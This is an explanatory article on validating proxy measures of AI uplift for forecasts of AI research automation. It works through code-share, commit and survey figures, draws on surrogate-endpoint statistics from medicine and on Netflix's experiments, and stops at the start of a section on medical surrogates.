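# Validating Proxy Measures of AI Uplift for Automation Forecasts

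## AI uplift, and why forecasters measure it through proxies

AI uplift is the ratio of what people achieve with AI to what they would have achieved without it, or with an older model. An uplift of 1 means that AI made no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that people achieved twice as much. Forecasters need an estimate of this ratio to predict how AI will change an economy, or how soon AI research will be automated, since better AI may help to build still better AI. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because the same person can't work the same day both with AI and without it. Forecasters therefore rely on proxies, which are related quantities that are easier or quicker to measure.

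Proxies for AI uplift can differ widely, as they do in figures that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given about its own work in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Yet in April the company described itself as "well short of" a doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, compared that statement with the code figure.

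Some of these numbers quickly became outdated. By October Claude was writing 90% of the code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The lowest figure is also open to dispute, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The spring figures still illustrate the problem, since a forecaster who wants one number for "how much AI helps" could pick 8, 4 or something under 2 and arrive at very different forecasts from the same model.

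### What the ratio can refer to

These figures could all be accurate, because they measure different things. Speed uplift is how much faster people finish a given set of tasks with AI. Value uplift is how much more valuable a person's whole output is after they have rearranged their work around AI. In a survey of technical workers, METR told respondents to judge value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", which is vaguer than time but closer to what an employer pays for.

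Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's effective output, holding computing power fixed. A researcher uplift of ten is not the same as a team of ten, since ten people have to divide the work and keep each other informed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), also of METR, compares an uplift of ten to a bubble in which the researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Research acceleration is the factor by which an organisation's AI progress is faster than it would be without AI assistance.

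The right kind of uplift to measure depends on the forecast. Someone pricing a software project needs speed uplift on that project's tasks. A forecast of economic output needs value uplift, and a forecast of when AI research takes off needs research acceleration. Of the spring figures, only Anthropic's statement about its overall pace concerns research acceleration. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because Anthropic has not published its method.

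### One working day, three answers

Even speed uplift has more than one value for the same person on the same day. In an example from METR's work on coding transcripts, a researcher spends four hours coding and four hours in meetings. AI makes her coding four times faster but doesn't speed up the meetings.

Her old workload now takes five hours instead of eight, with one hour of coding and four of meetings. That is an uplift of 8/5, or 1.6. But she still works eight hours a day. If she keeps splitting them evenly between coding and meetings, she does in four hours of coding with AI what used to take sixteen. Adding the four hours of meetings, she now does twenty hours of work at her old pace, an uplift of 20/8, or 2.5.

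Both calculations are correct. The 1.6 is her uplift on old tasks, the mix of work she did before AI, and the 2.5 is her uplift on new tasks, the mix she does now. Neither is her value uplift. Work that would have taken her twenty hours before AI would be worth 2.5 times as much as eight hours' work only if the thirteenth hour's worth of code were as useful to her as the first and the extra code required no more meetings.

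How useful it is depends on how far code can stand in for the rest of her job. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, illustrates the point with a simple rule in which value is the square root of one kind of output times the other. Applied to this researcher, the rule gives √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI and √(16 × 4) = 8 after it, a value uplift of exactly 2. (Under this rule an even split is the best use of her day both before and after, so she has made no mistake.)

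*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that value uplift, here 2, must lie between the other two uplifts, here 1.6 and 2.5, whenever people divide their time to get the most value and doubling every task doubles the value. With AI, she could have kept her old mix of tasks and done 1.6 times as much of everything, so the mix she chose must be worth at least 1.6 times her old day. Before AI, she could have done her new mix at 1/2.5 of its present size but preferred her old mix, so her new day can be worth at most 2.5 times her old one. Economists have used the same argument since the 1920s to put bounds on the cost of living when prices change.

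The bounds are tight when AI helps a little, but so wide that they are nearly useless when it helps a lot. The bounds below assume a day that starts out half coding and the square-root rule for value. The rows for 2x and 5x match METR's examples.

| Speedup on coding | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4x | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5x | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |
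| 25x | 1.92 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 100x | 1.98 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

In this example, uplift on old tasks can never exceed 2, because half of the old day does not shrink, while uplift on new tasks has no upper limit. A forecaster who measures time savings on the work people now do with AI is measuring the right-hand column, which becomes a worse guide to value as the tools get faster.

### Code that was not worth writing before

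Value uplift can also fall below both speed figures. In the fourfold speedup example, the researcher now produces code that would once have taken her sixteen hours. Four of those hours correspond to the code she used to write, and the other twelve are extra. If each old hour of meetings or original coding counts as one unit of value, her old day was worth 8 units. If the extra code is worth only a quarter of a unit per old hour, because much of it is dashboards and small conveniences, her new day is worth 4 + 4 + (12 × ¼) = 11 units, a value uplift of about 1.4. If the extra code is worth a tenth of a unit per old hour, value uplift drops to 1.15. Value uplift is below 1.6, the lower of the two speed figures, whenever the extra code is worth less than 0.4 units per old hour.

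This is possible because one of the proof's assumptions has failed, as can happen for ordinary reasons. Perhaps she is using her time badly, and wrote dashboards because she overestimates how much AI helps her or because she enjoys coding with it. She could instead have scaled up her old mix to 6.4 hours of meetings and 1.6 hours of coding. Or perhaps she had no better work to do, and 1.6 times the meetings would not have produced 1.6 times the value. METR lists mistaken beliefs about uplift and time spent learning a tool for later use among the things that could make the ordering fail.

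She was engaging in task substitution, which means taking on tasks with AI that would not have been worth doing without it. This can be sensible. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would have taken him months and now takes minutes, so his measured speedup is very large. But he had built almost none before, and Cunningham and Whitfill take that as evidence that the apps were never worth much relative to the time needed to build them. METR's staff call such jobs "Cadillac tasks".

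His choices do limit what the value could be. If a job would take forty hours by hand and one hour with AI, and someone would do it only with AI, it is presumably worth between one and forty hours of their ordinary work. A speed measure counts the full forty. Anthropic reports an example from its own engineering. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. The fixes were plainly useful, but Anthropic also presents them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

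Speed gains can also understate AI's value. AI can help people do better work as well as more of it, and hours saved on existing tasks don't measure the improvement in quality.

### From tool use to progress

Several steps link an engineer's use of a coding tool to improvements in a company's models. The tool produces code, the code shortens tasks, shorter tasks let people get more done, and their work advances the company's research. The proxies that are easiest to measure come from the early steps.

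Use of an AI tool is weak evidence of how much code gets produced, because AI may only be writing what engineers would have typed themselves. The share of code written by AI is also limited as a measure because it can't exceed 100%. By Kwa's account, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Two quarters later, output had more than tripled again, an increase the share could hardly reflect.

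Producing more code does not necessarily finish a task sooner. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and somebody still has to check them. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. Estimating a person's output from task time means accounting for the meetings and dashboards in the example above, as well as a selection effect. People use AI on tasks where they expect it to help, so the savings on those tasks overstate the savings on the rest.

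Organisations also add delays. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Faster coding speeds up some of this work, but large experiments still need computing power and time. METR acknowledges in its survey that even a perfect measure of each researcher's value uplift would be only a proxy for the effect on AI progress, because it would leave out changes in how the organisation works and any research that AI does on its own.

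Cotra has put rough numbers on these last steps, starting from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the required labour uplift is the square of the algorithmic speedup. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra estimates a labour uplift of four to nine, then raises it to something like ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

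Applying the same arithmetic forwards, from researcher uplift to overall progress, partly reconciles the spring figures. If the staff's fourfold estimate were a true researcher uplift, algorithms would improve about twice as fast and overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times its old pace, which is well above 1 but less than double. Kwa estimates a researcher uplift of about 2.5 from the eightfold increase in code, though others at METR disagree with him, and that would make overall progress only 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast. This doesn't prove that the staff were right, but using 4 or 8 as the research acceleration in a forecast would be a large error even if every engineer had reported honestly and all the code were good.

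### Why not measure the outcome itself?

Forecasters of AI progress therefore want to know the research acceleration, but few people can measure it. Outsiders cannot see inside AI companies, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public metrics to narrow that gap. METR did have inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the report's most informative evidence. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, are public, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how well their results carry over to productivity in real work.

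The clearest way to learn how AI affects people's work is a randomized trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. In early 2025, METR ran one that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each coding task. Random assignment spreads hard tasks and bad days about equally across the two conditions, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck can be attributed to AI. Such trials are expensive, and they become more expensive as AI improves because developers give up more by working without it. It is also not possible to randomize a whole company's research programme.

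Trials also leave a margin of error, which researchers usually state as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated studies. Among ten developers in METR's trial, the interval for added lines in code changes made with AI permitted was 1.22 to 2.57 times the number in changes made without it. If AI inflated line counts by the same factor at Anthropic, correcting for it would reduce the eightfold rise in code to between 3.1-fold and 6.6-fold. The interval covers only chance variation, so it doesn't account for changes in the tools since 2025 or the possibility that lines of code were the wrong thing to count.

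Medical trials sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a proxy for judging a treatment's effect on the true outcome. For example, counting the strokes that a drug prevents can take years and thousands of patients, so a trial may measure blood pressure instead. In studies of AI uplift, the treatment is access to AI, the surrogate may be task time or lines of code, and the true outcome is the value of the work or the pace of AI progress. A surrogate can correlate with the true outcome and still misrepresent the treatment's effect on it. The engineers who merged the most code before AI may well have been the most productive, but the extra code that AI now brings may still be worth very little.

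## Statistical tests for a surrogate endpoint

Medical statisticians have argued since the late 1980s about how to tell reliable surrogates from misleading ones, and the question became urgent when two drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats were found to increase the death rate. Their methods also apply to other treatments. Suppose a company gives AI access to a random half of its developers. The treatment Z is AI access, the surrogate S is the number of commits (saved batches of changes to a codebase) a developer makes in a month, and the true outcome T is the value of the developer's work. The company can count commits at the end of the month but may need a year to learn what the work was worth, so it would like to judge the AI by commits alone.

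### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, quote his demand that a surrogate "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". Prentice turned this into a definition: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write it as

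f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T),

where f(S | Z) is the distribution of the surrogate within each treatment group. For the company, this means that AI access changes the distribution of commits exactly when it changes the distribution of value. Checking that directly would take a large number of experiments that recorded both. Prentice's criteria are conditions that researchers can look for in a single trial:

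- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): AI access changes the number of commits.
- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): AI access changes the value of the work.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): a developer's commits help to predict the value of their work.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among developers with the same number of commits, those with AI and those without produce the same value.

The last of these is the key condition. If it holds, the commit count captures AI's full effect on value, so once the count is known, knowing whether the developer had AI doesn't help predict value. The condition that commits predict value is much weaker, and Buyse and colleagues expect any sensible surrogate to meet it. Showing that productive developers make more commits establishes only this weaker condition.

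The criteria are awkward to use. They require a clear effect of AI on value, which is odd because a company that had already found one would no longer need commits. The key condition also requires that there be no difference, and a statistical test can detect a difference but can't prove that there is none. In a trial of twenty developers, AI users might produce much less value per commit than their colleagues, and the test would probably miss it. A small, noisy trial therefore passes more easily than a large, careful one. Buyse and colleagues add that the criteria match Prentice's definition exactly only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no quantities.

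They also applied the criteria to two large trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with time to disease progression as the surrogate and survival as the true outcome. Adding a third drug delayed progression, with a p-value of 0.013 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing). The p-value for survival was 0.079, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so on a strict reading the surrogate failed. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

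### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers should estimate how much of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, instead of testing whether all of it does. Let β be the total effect of AI access on value, and let β_S be the effect that remains when a regression compares developers with equal numbers of commits. The proportion explained is

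PE = 1 − β_S / β.

If AI raises value by 10 units overall but by 2 units among developers with equal commits, the proportion explained (PE) is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Commits then appear to account for 80% of the effect. Prentice's key condition corresponds to a PE of 1.

Despite its name, PE can take any value, so it is not a proportion. In the ovarian cancer trials, the total effect on survival was 0.149 on a logarithmic scale. The effect was −0.051 among patients whose disease had progressed at the same time. PE was therefore 1.34, as if the surrogate explained 134% of the effect. In a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, an eye disease, Buyse and colleagues used vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. They estimated a PE of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.19 to 1.41. That interval is compatible with a surrogate that explains none of the effect and with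 one that explains more than the whole effect.

PE is unstable because it divides by β, the treatment's total effect. When that effect is small or uncertain, a slight change in β changes the ratio greatly, and *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that the measure is undefined when the total effect is zero. This is a serious problem for studying AI access, because the company may want to find out whether the effect on value is near zero. PE also assumes that the remaining effect is the same at every level of the surrogate. If AI users fall further behind in value as their commit counts rise, PE has no single meaning. This problem appeared in the ovarian cancer data when Buyse and colleagues added two smaller trials.

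### Why correlation is not enough

A proxy that correlates well with value can still give the wrong sign for AI's effect on value. In a hypothetical example, developers without AI average 10 commits a month, each worth 1 unit, while developers with AI average 15, each worth 0.6 units. Value is exactly proportional to commits within each group, but AI raises commits by 50%, from 10 to 15, and lowers value by 10%, from 10 to 9.

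This can happen in ordinary ways. AI might lead developers to split the same work into smaller commits, or to add the dashboards and conveniences of the earlier example instead of doing better work. At the old value of 1 unit per commit, the five extra commits would have added 5 units, but all fifteen commits are now worth 0.4 units less each, which subtracts 6 and leaves a net loss of 1 unit.

The toy case meets the first three of Prentice's conditions but fails the key one, because a developer with twelve commits produces 12 units of value without AI and only 7.2 with it. Detecting this failure requires value data from both groups. A company with only pre-AI records would see a perfect correlation between commits and value and forecast a 50% gain.

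PE indicates a problem, but erratically. At ten commits, the average without AI, the gap between the groups is −4 units and the total effect is −1, so PE is 1 − 4 = −3. At fifteen commits, the gap is −6 and PE is −5. PE also changes sharply if we vary only the value of a commit made with AI and keep measuring at ten commits. When each such commit is worth 0.66 units, average value is 9.9 and PE is −33. At 0.67 units, average value is 10.05 and PE is +67. An increase of 0.01 units per commit therefore moves PE from far below zero to far above one, although the quality of the surrogate barely changes.

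Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. In it, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even to surrogates that meet the formal criteria then in use. Therefore, even if AI raises commits and commits raise value, AI could still lower value.

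In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified the conditions required for the paradox to arise. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate and runs in the opposite direction. This happens in the toy case, where AI lowers the value of every commit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives a medical example in which a cancer treatment carries a risk of lethal toxicity that grows in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, so improving the surrogate may not lengthen life. Among developers, the equivalent might be a review burden that grows with every commit.

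Confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, can also produce the paradox. For example, developers who know a codebase well may make more commits and also do more valuable work. An AI tool that increased commits without improving developers' knowledge would not bring the value that used to come with more commits.

The remaining possibility is that the people whose surrogate improves are not the people for whom an improvement matters. Suppose a developer's value equals their number of commits up to ten, and further commits add nothing. Without AI, every developer makes ten commits. With AI, half of them lose time to the tool and fall to 4, while the other half rise to 26. Average commits rise to 15, but average value falls 30%, from 10 to (4 + 10)/2 = 7. This happens even though Prentice's key condition holds perfectly, since a developer's value depends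 only on their commits.

Statisticians have since looked for conditions that exclude the paradox. Most of these conditions involve unobservable quantities, but *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes some that researchers can test on data.

### Comparing like with like

Prentice's key condition is flawed because it compares developers who used AI with developers who made the same number of commits without it, and the two groups may be quite different.

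Suppose that half the developers are strong and half are ordinary. Strong developers make 12 commits without AI and 18 with it, and each of their commits is worth 1.2. Ordinary developers make 8 without AI and 12 with it, each worth 0.8. The averages are again 10 and 15. AI doesn't change the worth of anyone's commits, so commits and value both rise by 50%, and the company could safely use one to predict the other. But the developers who made 12 commits without AI are the strong ones, who produced a value of 14.4, while those who made 12 with AI are the ordinary ones, who produced 9.6. Anyone comparing these two groups would wrongly conclude that AI had cut the worth of a commit by a third.

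Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002, which they called principal stratification. Each developer has two potential commit counts, S(0) without AI and S(1) with it. Researchers would group developers by this pair of counts. Here, strong developers form one group, (12, 18), and ordinary developers form another, (8, 12). AI access doesn't change which group a developer belongs to, so comparing developers with and without AI within a group reflects the effect of AI rather than differences between developers.

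On this approach, S is a principal surrogate if the treatment does not change the outcome among people whose surrogate it does not change. In symbols, T(0) and T(1) have the same distribution among people with S(0) = S(1) = s, for every s. Weir and Taylor explain that this ensures what Frangakis and Rubin called causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. A surrogate must also predict the outcome well in later studies that measure only the surrogate. In the original toy case, commits fail the causal requirement because a developer who would make ten commits with or without AI produces 10 units without it and 6 with it.

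Researchers cannot observe both of a developer's potential commit counts. They observe S(1) if the developer has AI and S(0) if not, so they need further assumptions to guess which group each developer belongs to. A trial that randomizes tasks, like METR's in early 2025, makes the guess easier because each developer works in both conditions, although each task is done in only one. A deeper limitation is that the condition concerns developers whose commit counts AI would not change, while the company mostly cares about those whose counts it would. Chen, Geng and Jia include principal surrogates among those still subject to the surrogate paradox.

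### Evidence from many trials

The methods described so far test a surrogate within one group of people. Buyse and colleagues took a more empirical approach. If a surrogate is meant to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, researchers can gather many trials that measured both effects and check how well the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome.

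Their model has two levels. Within trial i, person j has a surrogate and an outcome:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

Here α_i is the effect of AI on commits in trial i, β_i is its effect on value in the same trial, the μ terms are the averages without AI, and the ε terms are individual variation. Two measures of agreement follow:

R²_indiv = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT)

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb)

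Individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between commits and value across developers, after adjusting for trial and treatment. It measures whether developers who make more commits produce more value. Trial-level R-squared is the squared correlation between the effects α_i and β_i across trials. It measures whether AI raises value most in the trials where it raises commits most. (A fuller version of the formula also uses each trial's average surrogate level to predict the effect on value.) Buyse and colleagues require both figures to be close to 1, but the trial-level figure bears more directly on whether a company can use commits to judge AI.

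The two can differ widely. In the toy case, individual-level R-squared is about 0.94, assuming the groups are the same size and have the same spread of commits. It is below 1 only because the formula pools groups whose commits differ in worth. Suppose five companies each run such a trial, and a commit made without AI is worth 1 at all of them.

| Company | Change in commits | Worth of a commit with AI | Change in value |
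|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50% | 0.6 | −10% |
| B | +20% | 0.9 | +8% |
| C | +100% | 0.5 | 0% |
| D | +30% | 1.0 | +30% |
| E | +80% | 0.6 | +8% |

Value tracks commits perfectly within each group at every company, but the trial-level R-squared is only 0.17. Across trials, larger increases in commits even go with slightly smaller gains in value.

Buyse and colleagues tested two surrogates on real trial data, and one did well while the other did poorly. For ovarian cancer they had only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave 50 units in all. Trial-level R-squared was about 0.94 and individual-level R-squared was 0.89. They concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival, although it had failed a strict reading of Prentice's criteria and had a PE above 1. For macular degeneration, with 36 treatment centres as units, trial-level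 R-squared was 0.69 and individual-level R-squared was 0.48. They judged vision at six months a poor surrogate for vision at one year, even though it is the same measurement taken earlier.

This approach needs data from many trials, because a forecast based on one isn't credible. With one trial, researchers can calculate only the relative effect, β/α, and must assume that this ratio is the same everywhere. In the toy case the ratio is −10%/50%, or −0.2, which implies that an AI tool that doubled commits would lower value by 20%.

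A surrogate can look better than it is when it is tested on only a few trials. In *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) studied five schizophrenia trials that measured a symptom scale and the clinician's overall impression of the patient. Trial-level R-squared was 0.96 when they used the trials as units, and 0.59 when they used the 176 investigators instead. They distrusted the higher figure because a line can fit five points well by chance. The lower figure was also imprecise, because many investigators had treated too few patients.

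A high trial-level R-squared also describes only the treatments used to estimate it. Buyse and colleagues warn that applying the result to a new treatment takes a "leap of faith", which in medicine rests mainly on biology. A cancer researcher can argue that a new drug works much like the old ones, but every new AI model is arguably a new treatment, and a change in how it writes code could change the relationship between commits and value.

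### How large an effect on the proxy is large enough

Some health agencies have set cut-offs for R-squared, but it is hard for a company that has measured a 50% rise in commits to tell from an R-squared whether to expect a gain in value. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) answered a similar question with the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome.

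The calculation starts from a line fitted through earlier trials. Suppose that the line is

predicted effect on value = −0.05 + 0.3 × (effect on commits),

and that the prediction for a new trial has a margin of 0.2 either way. The intercept of −0.05 means that AI would be expected to cost 5% of value if commits didn't change, perhaps because people spend time learning the tool. The threshold is the point at which the lower end of the prediction reaches zero:

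−0.05 + 0.3x − 0.2 = 0, so x = 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.83.

Commits must therefore rise by 83% before the company can confidently predict a gain. With a 50% rise, the best guess is a 10% gain in value, but the range runs from a 10% loss to a 30% gain. The toy case's 10% loss is at the bottom of that range. The best guess is positive only when commits rise by more than 17%, so between 17% and 83% the company should expect a gain but can't be confident of one.

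The margin depends partly on trial-level R-squared. Molenberghs and colleagues give the variance of the prediction, leaving aside errors in estimating the line, as

(1 − R²_trial) × (variance of the effects on value across trials).

If those effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, a 95% margin of 0.2 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.74. Even with an R-squared that sounds fairly good, commits must rise 83% to establish that AI helps at all. Halving the margin would lower that threshold to 50%.

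In practice, the required effect is larger because the line itself is uncertain when there are few trials. This widens the margin, especially for effects far from those in earlier trials. Molenberghs and colleagues therefore distinguish a surrogate's potential validity, which assumes perfect knowledge of the line, from its practical validity with the trials that exist. Even practical validity assumes that the new trial's effect on commits is known exactly, so a small trial that measured an 83% rise would not be enough.

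They also advise setting the threshold well within the range of effects seen in earlier trials. If the trials behind this line had produced rises of 20% to 100%, a threshold of 83% would be near the top of the range. An eightfold rise like that in Anthropic's merged code would far exceed the threshold, but the line could not be used to predict the effect of an increase that large.

### The surrogate index

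Companies and governments often have no collection of trials, but they may have one short experiment and a large set of older records. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) shows how to combine the two, using several short-term proxies together to predict a long-term effect.

The older records contain the proxies S, the long-term outcome T and background characteristics X, such as a developer's experience, but they needn't show who received the treatment. The experiment contains the treatment, the proxies and the characteristics, but ended too early to observe the outcome. The surrogate index is the outcome that the older records would lead one to expect for a person with given proxies and characteristics:

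μ(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x].

Researchers estimate this function from the records, calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. In the simplest, linear case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each proxy by that proxy's weight in the records and add the results.

Suppose the company's old records link a 10% difference in monthly commits to an 8% difference in yearly value, and AI raises commits by 50% in a six-week trial. An index built on commits alone would predict a 40% gain in value. A second proxy, the amount of a developer's code that colleagues still use a month later, may turn out to be the stronger predictor in the records, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.1 for commits. If AI raises this surviving code by only 10%, the predicted gain is 0.1 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 13%. Athey and colleagues make the same point with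 advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement also gets clicks from people who have no interest in buying. An index that also includes time spent on the website is less likely to overpredict purchases.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness.* Within the experiment, nothing apart from the measured characteristics influences both who gets AI and how they perform. Random assignment takes care of this.
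- *Surrogacy.* This is Prentice's key condition applied to the whole set of proxies. Developers with the same commits, surviving code and background should produce the same long-term value with AI as without it.
- *Comparability.* The proxies predict the outcome in the same way in the older records as in the experiment. If the records date from before AI, a commit must be worth as much now as it was then.

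The toy case violates the last two assumptions. An index fitted to records from before AI would value every commit at 1 and predict a 50% gain when the true effect is a 10% loss. A researcher can't detect the mistake from the two data sets, because the records don't show who had the treatment and the experiment doesn't include the outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable consequences in such data, and that the error can be any size when the outcome has no natural limits. A researcher who assumes that AI changes value by at most c among developers with equal proxies can limit the error from a failure of surrogacy to c, but c has to come from outside the data.

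Adding proxies makes surrogacy more plausible when AI may affect value through something the company hasn't measured, but it doesn't necessarily remove confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that proxies can carry all of a treatment's effect and still give the wrong answer if a hidden factor affects both the proxies and the outcome. The example of strong and ordinary developers shows how large the error can be. In the records from before AI, strong developers make 4 more commits than ordinary ones and produce 8 more units of value, so each commit appears to be worth 2 units. AI adds 5 commits on average, so the index predicts a gain of 10 units. The true gain is 5.2, because most of the difference in the records came from skill. The company could have included skill in X if it had recorded it. *The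 Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to extend the method to cases where such a factor is unrecorded.

### How well surrogate indices have predicted

Researchers can test an index where the long-term outcome is already known. Athey and colleagues used a 1980s job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. The trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years of follow-up, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover them from short-term employment, earnings and welfare receipt, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites as the older data.

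| Quarters of data used | Short-term effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The figures are in percentage points, and the true effect was 6.4. The raw effect after six quarters was nearly twice the long-term effect because the programme's early gains faded. The index corrected for this, and its standard error, a measure of chance error, was 35% smaller than that of the nine-year measurement. But with only one quarter of data, the index was less accurate than the raw effect, so an index can also be used too early.

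The test had an important advantage because the other three sites ran the same programme. Their records included people who had been through it, so they would partly reflect any change it made to the link between early and later employment. If a company's records end before it adopted AI, they can't show whether AI changed the link between its proxy and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues don't expect surrogacy to be convincing in any single application. They propose a "library" of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results across several studies, so that researchers can start from proxies with a record of success. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) offers one such entry, from a business that tracked revenue for 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual long-term revenue.

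The largest of these tests comes from Netflix and uses its A/B tests, which are randomized experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took 1,098 variants from 200 tests of the company's personalization algorithms and asked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. For each user, a regression predicted the outcome's daily average over 63 days from its first 14 daily values. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, calls this kind of index an autosurrogate because the only proxy is an early reading of the outcome itself.

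The index and the full measurement reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most variants made no detectable difference. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have been right for about 79% of variants. (The share for the index was 86.5%. If both shares are correct, the two methods can have agreed on at most 92.5%, so the figures don't quite fit together.)

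The results for successful variants are more informative. Of the variants that the index identified as worth launching, 79% were also clear improvements at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the clear improvements at 63 days, and none of the variants it identified turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would have to run about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed improvements. They consider this worthwhile because shorter tests could raise the company's testing capacity by as much as 300%.

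The Netflix result is good evidence that an index can help to choose among many small changes to a mature product, but much weaker evidence for the proxies that forecasters of AI uplift use. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some agreement between the two was guaranteed. Commits are not an early measurement of the value they stand in for, so a closer parallel would be an index that predicted subscriptions from clicks. Netflix could also tolerate errors that a forecaster could not. If one launch in five brings no clear improvement, the other four make up for it, but a forecaster with a single estimate of AI uplift has no others to average it with.

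*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a proxy that Netflix has since built from several metrics. Its researchers fitted a weighted combination of the metrics to the effects measured in past experiments, much as Buyse and colleagues did with medical trials. They compared it with the old proxy on 123 past tests, and the company adopted it. They had chosen tests similar to those the new proxy would later be used to evaluate, such as improvements to recommendation algorithms, so its success gives little reason to trust it for other kinds of changes.

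## Surrogates that misled in medicine and online services, and some that held

Encainide and flecainide, two heart drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, made surrogates an urgent question. After a heart attack, people with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly than people with few, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming report in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that doctors were prescribing drugs of this type to hundreds of thousands of patients a year by the time a placebo-controlled trial measured deaths.

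### Heartbeats, cholesterol and bone

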